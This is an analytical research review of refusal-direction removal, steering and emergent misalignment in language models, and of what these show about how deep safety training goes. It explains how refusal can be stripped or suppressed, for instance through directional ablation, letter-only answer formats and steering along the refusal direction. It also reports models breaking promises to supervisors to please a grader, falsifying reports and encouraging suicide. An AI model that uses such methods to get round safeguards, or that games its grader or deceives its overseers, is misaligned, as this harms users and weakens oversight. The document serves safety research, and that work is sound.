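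The edited models could still do the task and formatted their answers correctly every time. All four models were consistent, changing their prediction in only 5% to 9% of repeated attempts. However, Gemma became less specific about what would change its prediction, giving a concrete price or level in 85% of its answers, down from 95% before the edit. Overall, the edit seems more likely to have changed the models' inclinations than to have caused general damage.

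### Does this rule out unmasking?

Fafuła gives two reasons to reject the idea that removing refusal released opinions the models already had. The unedited models never refused the task, so refusal could not have been suppressing their opinions. Releasing suppressed opinions should also have made both models more confident, but Gemma became slightly less confident.

The first reason is the better one, but it has a gap. The refusal signal might make a model more cautious even when it is too weak to make it refuse. Removing the signal would then make the model somewhat more optimistic even where it had never refused. This is less likely if the signal is near zero on harmless requests, as it usually is, but Fafuła didn't measure it on the stock task.

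The second reason counts only against the idea that refusal training makes every model timid in the same way. If each model had its own hidden dispositions, removing refusal could make one model more confident and another less. Gemma's average confidence also changed very little, although the share of its predictions with a confidence of 0.60 or lower rose from 16% to 30%.

A side effect of the edit could explain the opposite shifts more simply. Suppose a direction *u*, of length one, encodes confidence. Substituting the formula for directional ablation gives the confidence signal after the edit:

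u·x' = u·x − (u·r)(r·x)

The edit changes confidence whenever *u* and *r* are not at right angles and the activation has some component along *r*. If *r*·*x* is 5 and *u*·*r* is 0.1, confidence falls by 0.5. In another model with the same *r*·*x* but a *u*·*r* of −0.1, confidence rises by 0.5. The same edit can therefore raise confidence in one model and lower it in another, depending on the overlap between *u* and *r*. Fafuła proposes measuring this overlap but did not do so.

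*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found overlaps of this kind between the refusal direction and directions meant to change other behaviours. Steering with those directions also changed how easily attackers could get harmful answers from Qwen models. Removing the part of each direction that lay along the refusal direction consistently shrank this side effect. If steering another behaviour can affect refusal through the overlap, removing refusal could also affect other behaviours through it.

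Fafuła's evidence comes from two pairs of models doing one task, in Polish, in a single role. The third party who edited the models has not fully published the procedure, so the edit may have involved more than removing one direction. The files can also differ in other ways. For example, the edited Gemma came with an outdated chat template that garbled the prompt, so Fafuła discarded all the data from that run and repeated it with the correct template. The optimism could also be part of a more general shift towards positive or agreeable answers, and a task about stocks can't show whether it is.

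These results are good evidence that the two edited models differed from the originals in more than refusal. They are weaker evidence about why they differed, because Fafuła didn't compare the edit with a different edit of similar size.

### Noticing an injected thought

The best evidence for unmasking comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which studied whether models can detect changes to their own activations. The researchers added a direction for a concept, such as bread, to a model's activations. They told the model that they might have injected a thought, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In the control trials, they injected nothing.

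In Gemma 3 27B, removing the refusal direction raised the detection rate for injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%. The model both detected the injection and named the right concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. False alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. If the edit had just made the model more willing to answer "yes", false alarms should have risen about as much as correct detections.

The researchers think that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this denial suppresses accurate reports. To test this another way, they trained unedited models on about 1,000 pairs of replies to prefer the one that acknowledged something in the model that works like an internal state. Accurate detection improved in all five models. Training the models to prefer tentative replies had no such effect, and training them to prefer emotional ones mostly produced false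 alarms. Two different ways of weakening the denial thus improved detection, as the unmasking hypothesis predicts.

Removing refusal did not uncover the base model, however. Gemma's base version claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without one, about as often as in trials with one. It could not tell the two apart, so the ability to do so must have developed in post-training. In OLMo 3.1 32B, this ability first appeared after the stage that trains a model to prefer better replies to worse ones. Rerunning that stage without the safety examples weakened the ability only slightly. These results partly fit the reading of refusal as a gate, but they show that some of the abilities behind the gate come from post-training.

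The edit also seems to have damaged the model, which became incoherent when the researchers injected concepts at higher strengths that the original Gemma could handle. The features that normally make the model answer "no" remained after the edit, but some of the features that counteract them became less closely related to detection. The researchers suggest that the edited model may rely partly on evidence that the original did not use. Unmasking is still the most natural explanation here, but the edited model may have done the task somewhat differently.

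The study is about the ability to report accurately in an artificial setting. It doesn't show that the edited model revealed a hidden goal, and the researchers don't treat it as evidence of subjective experience.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

A second study of self-reports found nearly the opposite. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, planted the opening of a harmful answer in a model's reply and let the model continue. They then asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" They compared the answers with those the model gave about replies it had written without interference:

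recognition gap = share of natural replies it claims as intended − share of planted replies it claims as intended

On requests where the planted opening changed whether the model refused, Qwen3 14B classified 86.8% of its natural replies and 12.7% of the planted ones as its own. This gap of 74.1 percentage points was the largest of any model, and perfect classification would give a gap of 100. Across ten models, an average of 25.3% of planted replies were classified as the model's own.

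When models disowned a planted reply, about half of the Llama models' explanations cited a policy violation, and about half of the Gemma models' cited a failure of safety protocols. The researchers therefore removed the refusal direction from six models, and the gap fell to within six points of zero in all of them. In four of the six, it fell mainly because the edited model described more of the planted harmful replies as intended.

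The model did not choose the planted opening, so a claim to have intended it would be false for both the original and the edited model. Someone who accepts the unmasking hypothesis could read such a claim as a confession that the model had meant the harmful answer all along and that refusal had made it pretend otherwise, but that reading requires the claim to be true.

A simpler explanation is that the original model recognised the planted replies because it would normally have refused those requests. With refusal removed, a harmful reply no longer looks out of character, so the model has less reason to disown it. In a sense, the edited model describes itself correctly, since it might well have written such a reply without a planted opening. This supports the idea that the edit produced a different system, in which case the edited model's reports about its intentions are poor evidence about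 the original's intentions.

Self-reports also depended heavily on the question. When the researchers asked instead whether anyone had tampered with the reply, three of the Qwen models almost always answered no, whether or not someone had. A disposition that appears under one wording but not another is hard to attribute to the model in general.

### Why researchers remove random directions

Nguyen and colleagues then repeated the edit, removing random directions instead of the refusal direction. This also narrowed the gap in four of the six models. In three of these, removing the refusal direction narrowed it more than removing any of the ten random directions did. But in Qwen3 14B, which had the largest initial gap, removing a random direction narrowed it by about as much. The contrast was clearest in Gemma 3 27B, where the gap averaged 17.6 points with random directions removed and was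 2.4 points with the refusal direction removed.

Without this comparison, the researchers might have attributed the entire change to removing refusal, when part of it apparently comes from disturbing the network in almost any way. MMLU, a standard ability test, would not have revealed this, because both kinds of edit left scores within 2.1 points of the original.

Random directions are a useful comparison because they have almost nothing to do with refusal. In a space with *d* dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one is typically about 1/√d. Qwen3 4B's activations have 2,560 dimensions, so the typical similarity is about 0.02. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies a direction that controls whether a model declines to answer, reports the same figure for that model. In a single run, interventions along random directions had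 no clear systematic effect, which suggests that the study's main results depended on the particular direction.

Removing a random direction can also be too weak a comparison, because it can change the activation much less than removing refusal does. Suppose an activation has a length of 100 and contains 2,500 numbers. Its component along a random direction will typically be about 100/√2500 = 2. If its component along the refusal direction is 20, removing refusal changes the activation ten times as much, which could explain some of the difference in behaviour. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* therefore matches the size of the random edit to that of the refusal edit. The random edits mostly did not improve detection, so the improvement was specific to refusal.

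Comparing the removal of the refusal direction with the removal of a random one separates the effects of that particular direction from those of a general disturbance. It can't show whether a specific effect is a disposition that refusal had hidden or a side effect of the removal, because the refusal direction might have a second function that a random direction lacks. To test this, researchers could remove directions for unrelated traits, such as formality, that account for as much variation in the activations as refusal does. If removing formality also made models optimistic about stocks, the optimism would have little to do with anything refusal had hidden.

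### What evaluators can learn

Safety evaluators can remove refusal to test whether a model that declines to answer a dangerous question has the knowledge to answer it. If the edited model answers correctly, the original almost certainly contained that knowledge, because the edit only removes something. This holds even if the edit also changed the model's dispositions.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) gives a harmless example. The researchers read summaries of court documents and found that the unedited model sometimes left out crucial details of the offence that the edited model, with refusal removed, kept. The unedited model had not refused to write a summary, so counting refusals would have missed the problem. The difference suggests that the unedited model could process these details but tended to omit them. An IT practitioner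 at the court also noticed that the edited model was wordier, as Fafuła's edited models were.

An edited model's failure is harder to interpret, because the original may have lacked the ability, the edit may have damaged it, or some refusal may remain. In the court study, the unedited model gave harmful answers to 14.5% of HarmBench requests. The researchers' edited version did so for 55.5%, and another edited version of the same model for 82.5%. An evaluator who tested only the researchers' version would have underestimated how often the model could comply.

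Edited models provide much weaker evidence about motives. Writing a scam email on request doesn't show that a model wants anyone to lose money, because a system that follows instructions would write it whether or not it cared about the result. The same model would probably also write a guide to help people recognise the scam. If it wanted the fraud to succeed, it would have a reason to write the guide badly.

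To look for motives, evaluators would have to study what a model does when nobody asks for harm. They could give it an ordinary task with an unnecessary harmful shortcut, or check whether it quietly does worse at work that would prevent harm. They would also need to compare the edited model with the original and with versions given other edits of similar size. If only the model without refusal took the shortcut, the refusal direction must have helped prevent this in the original. That still wouldn't show that the original had a motive to take it, because the direction may have been part of the original's decision-making.

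## Is refusal a fair test of how deep safety training goes?

Refusal is only one behaviour that developers train into a chat model, and it is unusually easy to isolate. A model usually either refuses or complies, makes clear which in its first few words, and uses similar wording for most refusals. Honesty, resistance to flattery and restraint during a long task have none of these features. So even if removing a direction proved that refusal was superficial, we couldn't extend that conclusion to the rest of safety training without testing other behaviours.

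### What makes refusal unusual

A refusal can often be identified by its first word. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, sampled more than 36,000 replies from Llama 3.1 8B to questions that test hazardous knowledge. Of the refusals, 99.5% began with "I", compared with 1.7% of the other replies. In ordinary chat models, the decision whether to refuse is often made before the reply begins, so researchers can look for it at a single position. In reasoning models, it can come later.

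Developers also train refusal directly, with examples they can add or leave out. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. OpenAI made it by filtering safety-related requests and refusals out of the post-training data, then rewarding the model for answering every request. Filtering out honesty would be much harder, because nearly every example reply contains claims that are true or false.

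| Behaviour | When the model has to get it right | How an evaluator can recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Usually once, at the start of the reply | Stock phrases |
| Honesty | Whenever it makes a claim | Comparing the claim with the facts and with what the model represents as true |
| Resistance to flattery | Whenever agreeing would please the user | Checking whether its answer changes with the user's opinion |
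| Restraint during a long task | Before every action | Comparing its actions with what the user authorised |

Small failure rates add up when a model makes many decisions. If a model stays within its authority in 99% of its decisions, and each decision is independent, it will complete a 200-decision task without a lapse only about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). The same model would pass 99% of tests that involve a single decision.

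In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how well models keep up a trained character over a conversation. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and compared the activations. These differed mainly along one axis, which tracked how closely a role resembled the model's default assistant character. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near that default, while emotionally vulnerable users and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within their normal range along the axis reduced the problem.

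The researchers conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to their assistant character. Such a character could be shallow without having a single point of failure, because it weakens over many turns. But the study tested conversations rather than long tasks, and the coding conversations, which are closest to long tasks, caused little drift from the character.

### Does refusal measure alignment at all?

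A commenter on *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* argued that obeying users is not misalignment. Nanda replied that refusal matters for preventing misuse but has little bearing on deceptive models.

Misuse happens when a model helps a user who has a harmful aim, whereas a deceptive model has an aim of its own that it hides from its developers. A deceptive model might refuse every harmful request, since refusing would make it look safe and do little to hinder its aim. Removing its refusal direction would reveal nothing about whether it was deceptive.

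OpenAI's helpful-only GPT-4o gives the commenter some support, because it was not malicious in general even though OpenAI had never trained it to refuse. Wang and colleagues gave it 44 prompts that might bring out malicious or unethical replies, such as a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. It scored 7% for misalignment because it failed in a few narrow areas. One of these failures was serious, since the model sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users.

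The commenter's point has a limit, because developers also want a model to consider people other than the user. A model that helps a stalker find someone obeys its user but disregards that person's safety. Refusal is therefore part of what developers mean by alignment, although it wouldn't show whether a model is honest with them.

### When the model may only answer with a letter

Epifantsev and colleagues show how much refusal depends on the form of the reply. They took 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge, and gave each one to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B in two forms. One form asked for only the letter of the correct option, and the other left out the options and let the model answer freely.

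When the models could answer freely, Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. When they had to pick a multiple-choice letter, they almost never refused, even on questions they usually refused when answering freely. Llama picked the correct letter about as often on those questions as on the ones it never refused, so it had the knowledge and used it in the multiple-choice format.

The researchers then tested the parts of the prompt separately, using questions that Llama usually refused in the open form. When the prompt contained only the question and its options, the probability that Llama's reply would begin with "I" was about 50%. Telling the model that this was a multiple-choice question left the probability between 34% and 52%. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter cut it to about 5%, wherever the instruction appeared in the prompt.

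The refusal signal was weaker too. For these questions, the cosine similarity between Llama's activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open form and less than 0.04 in the letter form, compared with about 0.03 for harmless requests. So the instruction seems to have stopped the signal from forming, rather than just preventing the model from expressing it.

To test whether choosing a letter competes with refusing, the researchers disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of "I" rose from less than 1% to about 5%, while disabling random heads made little difference. This supports the idea that the two compete, but disabling the heads restored only a small part of the refusals. In Qwen, the behaviour was similar but the internal evidence was much weaker.

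This is a problem for the decision reading, because the question's subject is equally dangerous in both forms. A defender could answer that a single letter helps the user less than an explanation, so a careful model might reasonably be more willing to provide it. The experiment can't rule this out, but it shows that a refusal rate partly depends on how a model is allowed to reply. Honesty doesn't require room for a particular phrase, since a model can tell the truth or lie with one letter.

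### Directions for character traits

Arditi and colleagues left open whether other trained behaviours also depend on a single direction. Later researchers, including Arditi, extended the method to character traits and called the resulting directions persona vectors.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) adapted this method to base models. It studied evil, sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts), impoliteness and humour in OLMo 3 7B. For each trait, the model described what a character called Alex would do, once with a prompt that encouraged the trait and once with one that discouraged it. A second model discarded incoherent replies and those that didn't show the intended behaviour. The researchers then calculated each direction like the refusal direction, but averaged the activations over each whole reply, because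 a trait such as sycophancy can appear anywhere in it.

They repeated this at 17 points during pretraining. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished chat model, although their cosine similarity to the directions at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Steering sometimes had modest effects. In one test on a base model, adding the evil direction raised the average evil score by 11 points on a 100-point scale, from 1.5.

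Post-training changed how easily the directions could bring out each trait. Training on example replies weakened only the impoliteness direction. The evil and sycophancy directions weakened in the next stage, which trains the model to prefer better replies to worse ones. The researchers conclude that pretraining forms these traits and post-training "only tunes" how strongly the model expresses them. This conclusion is close to the gate reading, except that each trait has its own control.

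Sycophancy also takes several forms. Moskvoretskii and colleagues distinguish validating the user's emotions, failing to address a problematic view directly, and accepting a premise without challenging it. The share of replies that failed to address a problematic view directly fell during pretraining, while the other forms changed in different ways. A test that counted only explicit agreement would miss much of this behavior.

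### Broad misalignment from narrow training

A second line of research studies how bad behavior spreads from one subject to others. Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues reproduced this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. When a user wanted to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

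They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features, to see what the training had changed. They picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each. Ten had especially strong effects on misalignment. The strongest is normally active on speech by morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better.

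The ten features had different effects. The toxic persona feature increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did cause factual errors. No single feature reproduced the full pattern of any fine-tuned model, so misalignment seems to involve a few dimensions rather than one.

The misalignment didn't require training against refusal. The helpful-only GPT-4o became about as misaligned as the ordinary version after the same fine-tuning. But when the researchers trained o3-mini with reinforcement learning, the helpful-only version became more misaligned than the ordinary one, so earlier safety training may offer some protection.

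OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activity had fallen most. One of them is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, without making the replies incoherent. But when the researchers took the original GPT-4o and suppressed features that could restore good behaviour, one at a time, many of them did little to make it misaligned. Suppressing these features is the closest parallel here to removing refusal, but the result was different. The parallel is loose because each feature is narrow, whereas the refusal direction may combine many features.

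### Thin character, or a poor measure of thinness?

If evil, sycophancy and broad misalignment, like refusal, correspond to a few directions, then either all trained character is superficial or the number of directions doesn't show how superficial a trait is.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports the first interpretation. It proposes that alignment works through directions shared across many subjects, so training on insecure code weakens the directions that also keep a model from giving harmful advice. On this view, refusal is a fair test because every kind of good behaviour depends on the same easily weakened directions.

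But finding one direction per trait is partly a result of the method. Subtracting one average from another always gives one vector, however complicated the difference between the two sets of replies. Lu and colleagues measured the number of dimensions and found that 4 to 19 were enough to account for 70% of the variation among hundreds of role vectors. The main dimensions were nearly identical in the one base model they examined. If few dimensions meant little training, we would have to conclude that pretraining also taught the model little about character.

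*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the number of dimensions a feature occupies does not always determine how easily it can be removed. Nadaf had Qwen 2.5 14B process the same replies twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the replies were identical, the difference in activations reflected who was supposedly speaking. In each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of this difference. The four sets of directions overlapped about 657 times as much as random sets would.

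Nadaf then removed the shared directions at different times.

| When Nadaf removed the persona directions | Effect on broad misalignment |
|---|---|
| From the activations, throughout fine-tuning on bad advice | Fell from 27.7% to 0% |
| From the activations, after fine-tuning | Fell by about a third |
| By editing the weights, after fine-tuning | Three different edits failed |

Removing random directions during fine-tuning left misalignment at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to a model never trained on the bad advice produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of its replies, so adding these few dimensions is enough to cause the behaviour. But removing them after the model had learned the behaviour left most of it in place.

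The comparison with refusal isn't exact. Nadaf edited the activations at only three layers, whereas Arditi and colleagues edited them at every layer, so a stronger edit might have removed more. Removing the directions during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, so it may have blocked more than the spread of misalignment. All the results also come from one model.

A disposition that is hard to remove with one method might be easy to remove with another. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model they had made misaligned by training it on insecure code, and reduced its misalignment to 0.1% by fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, although some bad behaviours didn't fully disappear on a broader set of tests. These results also weaken the argument that alignment is uniquely superficial, since a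 little training could reverse misalignment too.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This is consistent with Nadaf's claim that the fine-tuning draws on something already in the model. It also helps explain how a small amount of training can have broad effects, because the training may only have to select a character that pretraining has already built. That selection may be shallow even if the character isn't, and counting directions can't distinguish this from a case where both are shallow.

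### Training that changes what a model pursues

The gate reading implies that post-training mainly controls which of a model's existing tendencies appear. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning also changes whose wishes a model follows. During this training, an automated grader scores the model's work. A model that aims to do what its developers intend and one that aims to satisfy the grader will behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

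To separate them, the researchers gave copies of a model opposite beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on invented articles and memos according to which the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a coding task. The researchers compared how often the copies broke the promise:

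grader's influence = rate when the grader rewards finishing − rate when the grader rewards honesty

They did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Grader's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

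The pattern also appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports. A separate set of 14 coding tests used preferences with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. During training, the model gave the grader's preferences more weight relative to those of users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so the late model had not simply become more responsive to anything in the documents.

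These results are hard to explain if post-training only adds a gate. The model had become much more sensitive to what it believed would earn reward, and this affected its behavior in tasks where it had nothing to refuse. But the experiment studied reinforcement learning for capabilities, so it doesn't show what safety training does. It also covers a single training run and mostly short tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in unintended ways.

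Training can also be superficial if a model's good behaviour depends on what it believes about its grader. The late model kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and an evaluator who saw only those replies might call it honest. Removing the refusal direction couldn't have revealed how heavily its honesty depended on that belief.

### What a representative test would sample

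A fairer test would start with refusal and several other behaviours, such as honesty when a lie would help to finish a task, each form of sycophancy, and restraint over hundreds of actions. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) offers a partial template. It defines directions for seven traits, including honesty, sycophancy, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), and measures how far a model moves along each during fine-tuning. Because its directions are fixed in advance, the method could miss a change that lies along none of them, so evaluators would also have to check the model's behaviour.

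The test should compare the base model, the model after training on example replies, the model after preference training, and versions from early and late in reinforcement learning. OLMo 3's evil and sycophancy directions weakened at a different stage from its impoliteness direction, and o3's sensitivity to the grader grew within a single stage. Comparing only the base model and the finished chat model would miss both changes.

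Removal should be one measure among several. Evaluators could also count how many training examples it takes to reverse each behaviour, change what the model believes about its grader, vary the form in which it must reply, and check whether the behaviour lasts through a long conversation. They would need to apply equally strong edits to each behaviour, and to some abilities from pretraining for comparison. If the edits removed refusal but not honesty or restraint, the gate reading would be right only about refusal, not about safety training in general. If they removed all three much more easily than the abilities from pretraining, and the other measures showed the same pattern, refusal would be a fair sample of safety training.

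## Does deeper safety training make refusal harder to separate?

If refusal is easy to remove because safety training is shallow, deeper training should make it harder to remove. When training ties refusal to written reasoning or to the recognition of harm, erasing one direction should either leave refusals in place or damage other abilities as well. The decision reading does not imply this, because a model can assess a request in depth and still represent its decision to refuse along one direction.

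The evidence is mixed. Refusal seems harder to remove cleanly from reasoning models, but this may partly reflect how well researchers estimated the refusal direction. Some training methods also make refusal harder to remove but don't improve the model's judgement.

### Where reasoning models decide

A reasoning model could decide whether to refuse at any point in its reasoning. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2026) looked for that point in four open-weight models. Two DeepSeek models and Qwen3 8B learned to reason by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B learned to reason by reinforcement learning, and its safety training used a method called deliberative alignment.

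Deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy before it replies. In the first stage, the model learns from examples to recall the policy and work out how it applies. In the second, a judge model scores its replies partly on safety, and reinforcement learning favours the high-scoring ones. In the examples that Yamaguchi and colleagues publish, gpt-oss reasons that its policy disallows a request, so it must refuse.

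Deliberative alignment is plausibly a deeper form of safety training, because the model learns the content of a policy as well as how to decline. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) also describes the method as deep, though it attributes unsafe behaviour to the base model.

To test whether the reasoning matters, Yamaguchi and colleagues gave each model 2,446 harmful or borderline requests. Each model reasoned about every request five separate times and wrote five replies after each piece of reasoning. An automated judge scored the replies from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the reasoning made no difference, replies that followed the same reasoning would vary as much as those that followed different reasoning.

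Replies varied much less when they followed the same reasoning. In the DeepSeek model based on Llama, the average standard deviation fell from 0.212 across all replies to 0.108 among replies that followed the same reasoning. In gpt-oss, it fell from 0.045 to 0.003. These averages exaggerate the effect somewhat. If one of 25 replies complied by chance, the standard deviation would be 0.196 across all 25 but would average 0.08 across the five groups that shared reasoning. But chance can't explain the clearest cases. For one request about identity theft, the DeepSeek model refused every time after three of its pieces of reasoning and complied every time after the other two.

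These runs all have the same activations at the end of the prompt and diverge only when the model starts to write. So in these cases, no signal at the end of the prompt could have determined whether the model would refuse.

But a model that reasons first doesn't necessarily deliberate carefully. In the same DeepSeek model, the outcome often depended on the first sentence of the reasoning. When the researchers made the model begin by working out how someone might commit identity theft, its replies scored 0.98 on average. When they made it begin by noting that someone was asking how to do this, it always refused. The same openings had broadly similar effects in the other DeepSeek model. In that sense the distilled models' safety was as shallow as an ordinary chat model's, except that it depended on the start of the reasoning rather than the start of the reply.

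In gpt-oss, the outcome emerged more gradually. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may copy the form of deliberation without its full function. However, gpt-oss is also the larger model, and this comparison covered only requests whose outcome depended heavily on the reasoning.

### Removing refusal from reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues calculated two refusal directions for each model, one from the end of the prompt and one from the reasoning, and removed them separately. They tested the edited models on 24 requests that all four models had always refused. The average compliance score rose to between 0.29 and 0.89, depending on the model and the direction. They conclude that removal is less reliable in these models than in chat models that don't reason.

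The edit also typically lowered the models' scores on tests of competition mathematics, graduate-level science and difficult reasoning puzzles by 5% to 30% in relative terms. A model that had solved half the problems would solve between 35% and 47.5% of them after the edit. But in the 2024 experiments on ordinary chat models, MMLU and GSM8K scores barely changed.

The tests may explain part of this contrast. A long chain of reasoning gives a model many chances to make a mistake that spoils the answer, so almost any disturbance could lower these scores more than MMLU scores. Yamaguchi and colleagues don't report removing random directions for comparison.

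Removal also looked more reliable on a broader test. Across 487 held-out requests, gpt-oss's refusal rate fell from 93.4% to 7.0% with one direction removed and to 3.5% with the other removed. After removal, all four models refused at most about 10% of the requests. The weaker results came from the 24 requests that every model had consistently refused, which were probably the hardest to get a model to answer.

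Removing the direction changed the reasoning as well as the reply. When someone asked for help setting up an illegal drug laboratory, the original gpt-oss wrote in its reasoning that its policy disallowed the request. The edited model wrote that the user might be a scientist and that part of the request sounded clandestine, but it complied anyway. If the model first judged the request in its reasoning and the direction only passed that judgment on to the reply, the edited model's reasoning should still have ended in a decision to refuse. The direction therefore seems to affect the reasoning too.

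### A deeper refusal or a poorer estimate?

Removal may have worked less well only because the researchers estimated the direction less accurately. In the DeepSeek model based on Llama, removing one of two directions gave an average compliance score of 0.29, and removing the other gave 0.89. Anyone who had tried only the first would have concluded that this model's refusals were hard to remove.

The researchers also compared requests that a model consistently refused with requests it consistently answered, drawing both from the same set of harmful and borderline requests. Earlier studies compared harmful requests with harmless ones, so the directions they found may represent something different from the directions found here.

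A second study of gpt-oss strengthens this doubt. Reblitz-Richardson calculated three directions. Removing the first coherently reversed only 4% of refusals, and removing the second reversed none. Removing the third stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. Yamaguchi and colleagues had more success with the same model, although one of their two directions left about 40% of attempts unfinished. When similar methods give such different results, failure with a few directions is weak evidence that no direction would work.

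A poor estimate is probably not the whole explanation, though. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered the same DeepSeek model away from refusal. Steering reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the model's original reasoning, 70% when they removed it, and 94% when the model wrote new reasoning while they steered it. If a poor estimate were the only problem, steering should have done badly in every condition.

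The new reasoning also kept 48% of this effect after Yang and colleagues stopped steering. The model thus seems to store its decision in its written reasoning as well as in its activations. If it has already written that it must refuse, those words stay in its input even when someone changes its activations. Recording the decision in two places makes refusal harder to override, even if the decision itself is no better.

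Newer models may also be somewhat harder to edit. In Young's comparison, three of four newer models kept more refusals than their predecessors after the refusal direction was removed, but only OLMo's increase, of 36.9 percentage points, was clearly larger than the margin of error. The newer models differ from their predecessors in many ways, so the comparison can't show that deeper safety training caused the increases.

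### Training the same base models in different ways

To isolate the effect of training, researchers need to start from the same base model. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B. They trained each model to imitate example replies, to imitate replies that first reason about safety, or to prefer better replies to worse ones. The preference training used a partly different set of prompts.

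They then measured how strongly each layer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones:

relative strength = length of the refusal direction before rescaling / average length of the activations

Dividing the difference by the length of the activations matters because activations tend to grow from layer to layer. A difference of 5 between activations of length 50 gives a relative strength of 0.1, while a difference of 20 between activations of length 400 gives only 0.05.

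In Llama and Qwen, plain imitation and preference training both produced a signal that peaked in the middle of the network and then declined. After training with reasoning, the signal rose gradually and never peaked sharply. In all three models, the refusal directions from imitation and preference training were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. So teaching a model to reason about safety seems to change how it represents refusal.

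The researchers steered the models but did not erase their refusal directions, so the results don't show that refusal became harder to remove. In Gemma, steering towards refusal reduced successful jailbreaks by up to 18.8 percentage points after training with reasoning, but by only 8 points after plain imitation. Training with reasoning therefore made Gemma easier to steer with a single direction. Steering a model towards refusal isn't the same as removing refusal, but this result doesn't support the prediction that deeper safety training makes refusal harder to separate.

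### Correcting a model and removing its safeguards

Nguyen and colleagues argue that safety training should produce refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, let developers strengthen safety without harming other abilities, and let them correct behaviour with small, targeted edits. None of the methods they studied achieved all three.

After preference training, jailbreaks succeeded against Gemma only 3.4% of the time, but the model also refused 31.6% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. Training with reasoning nearly eliminated these refusals, and Gemma responded well to steering. But it scored only 40% to 44% on a sample of MMLU questions, compared with 53% to 55% after plain imitation, and it had to write out its reasoning before answering, which takes more computation. Strong steering reduced Llama's scores on the same questions to between 0% and 4% with every training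 method.

The first and third aims can conflict, because the redundancy that protects refusal from damage also makes it harder to repair. Plain imitation had spread refusal evenly across Gemma's components, so steering one attention head hardly reduced harmful answers, apparently because the other heads compensated.

This trade-off was observed in three training methods and three fairly small models, and other methods might avoid it. But part of it would be hard to avoid in any model that a developer can correct by steering along the refusal direction. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal signal exceeds 5. A nurse's question about overdoses produces a signal of 6, and a request for help with poisoning someone produces 12. A developer could subtract 2 from every signal, and the model would answer the nurse but still refuse the poisoner. An attacker could steer along the same direction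 but subtract 8, and the model would answer both.

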